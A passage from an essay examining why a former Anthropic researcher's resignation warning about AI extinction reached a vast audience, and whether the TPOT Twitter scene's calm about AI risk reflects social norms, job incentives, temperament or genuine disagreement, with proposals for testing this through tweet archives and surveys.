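Sharma, who warned that "the world is in peril", was almost as earnest as Coxon but reached about a hundredth of the audience. Tone can't explain a difference that large. Lichtenberg thinks timing is the main reason. Polls turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them quickly was a good thing. Many readers therefore already had a reason to distrust AI companies, though that reason may have been their electricity bill rather than existential risk.

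Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it, and then repeat it to others. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this idea. A cascade can start by accident, for instance when a large account happens to share a post early. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience isn't a reason to think he is more likely to be right than Sharma was.

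The view count also doesn't measure agreement, because a view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can add several views. Lichtenberg nonetheless writes as though 100 million accounts had endorsed the warning. Goedecke describes readers who couldn't believe that AI researchers really think this way. Some suspected a publicity campaign or a plan to raise stock prices. Others argued that anyone who truly believed the warning would be bombing data centers instead of posting.

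The stock theory fits Coxon badly. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay six before any of their shares vest, so he left with none, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The data center argument is worse, because most people who think abortion is murder or that factory farming is an atrocity don't bomb anything. They think violence is wrong or that it wouldn't work. But the reaction does show that an earnest writer can say exactly what they mean on 169 million screens and many readers will still look for a hidden meaning.

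The episode provides very little evidence about TPOT itself. If 20,000 people belong to the scene, which is a generous guess, and each of them saw the posts five times, they account for 100,000 views, or about 0.06% of the total. The whole scene could have dismissed the posts without noticeably changing that total.

Coxon also wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If so, they have the same worry as the Penn State students, who thought they would look less competent. This is one former employee's account of unnamed people, but his colleagues' response makes it more believable. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said publicly that he puts the odds of extinction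 within a decade above 10%, and another Anthropic safety researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

### Three other reasons a feed can look calm

X's algorithm may favor jokes, so people's feeds could seem relaxed whatever the scene's norms about anxiety. *Shitposting Hangover* blames the decline of more careful posts partly on the algorithm and partly on newcomers who joined during the pandemic and wanted to gain followers quickly. The writer thinks Elon Musk's takeover of the site sped up a trend that had already begun.

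X's algorithm could plausibly explain the jokes, but it is a weak explanation for the calm. An algorithm that rewards engagement should also promote terror, as it evidently did in September. One way to separate the site's influence from that of TPOT's norms would be to check whether other groups on X, such as knitters and football fans, also joke more than they used to. If they do, the site is probably responsible, whereas TPOT's norms would better explain an increase found only there.

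Another possible reason is that some people in and around the scene work at AI companies or sell products built on their models, and they might lose money or a promotion by sounding alarmed. Taitague, who builds software products, says in *The State of AI Twitter* that people who post about AI are safest when they sound impressed, and that the incentives reward "constant optimism". This is one builder's opinion of a group that only partly overlaps with TPOT.

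Working at an AI company doesn't silence everyone. Hubinger gave his estimate while working at Anthropic, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. But signing with 1,100 colleagues is much safer than posting alone. Speaking is also easier at Anthropic, whose chief executive said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, than at a startup that will run out of money if customers get nervous. If jobs are the main reason for silence, worried members who teach yoga or work in a library should post about AI far more than equally worried members who write software.

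The simplest explanation is that fewer people in TPOT are worried. Some have heard the argument for doom many times and think it is wrong, as Rao does. Others may agree with it but not post about it, since people seldom post what all their friends already know. A feed in which 12% of the AI posts sound worried is what we would see if 12% of members were worried and everyone posted equally often.

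Temperament could produce the same result. Anxious people are probably more inclined to expect the worst from AI, and they may also be less likely to enjoy a place where strangers tease and flirt with them, so they might never join. The scene would then be calmer than the rationalist community even if no one had gone quiet, because of who likes TPOT rather than what its members have learned about AI.

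### Could the tweets settle it?

The Community Archive, a public database built by people in the scene, is a good place to start looking. It holds tweets from people who volunteered to upload their Twitter histories, many of whom belong to TPOT. A researcher could measure how often each person mentions AI, how alarmed they sound, and how many likes they get.

The archive doesn't include private messages, deleted accounts, or anything people chose not to write. People who are careful about what they say in public may also be less likely to hand over ten years of tweets. A study that picked accounts because they post a lot about AI would be even worse, since it would leave out the quiet members. The posts are also hard to classify. If Falkovich's friends could misread him, a program that labels thousands of tweets will probably label some jokes made out of fear as "dismissive".

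Likes would be more useful if the researcher compared posts by the same person. Say a member's earnest posts usually get 20 likes and their jokes get 60. If their earnest posts about AI danger also get 20, their followers prefer jokes. If those posts get only 8, their followers are less keen on earnest fear of AI in particular. That would be decent evidence for a norm, although followers might also be bored with the subject or disagree.

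A confidential survey could help show whether the scene silences members who worry about AI. Researchers could ask 200 members a clear question, such as how likely it is that AI will kill most people by 2100, and compare the answers with what each person has posted. If 80 of the 200 were worried and wrote about 40% of the posts on AI, nobody could reasonably claim that the scene was silencing them. If they wrote 12%, the next step would be to check whether they also post less about food, sex and meditation, since they may just tweet less in general.

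Even this survey would miss cases where norms can change what people believe. Someone who spends five years among friends who treat dread as something to recover from may stop feeling it, and later stop believing there was much to dread. They would truthfully tell the researcher they aren't worried, and their posts would match. To detect this change, the researcher would have to ask people when they join and again a few years later, then find out whether those who became calmer had come across better arguments or had just spent time with calmer friends.
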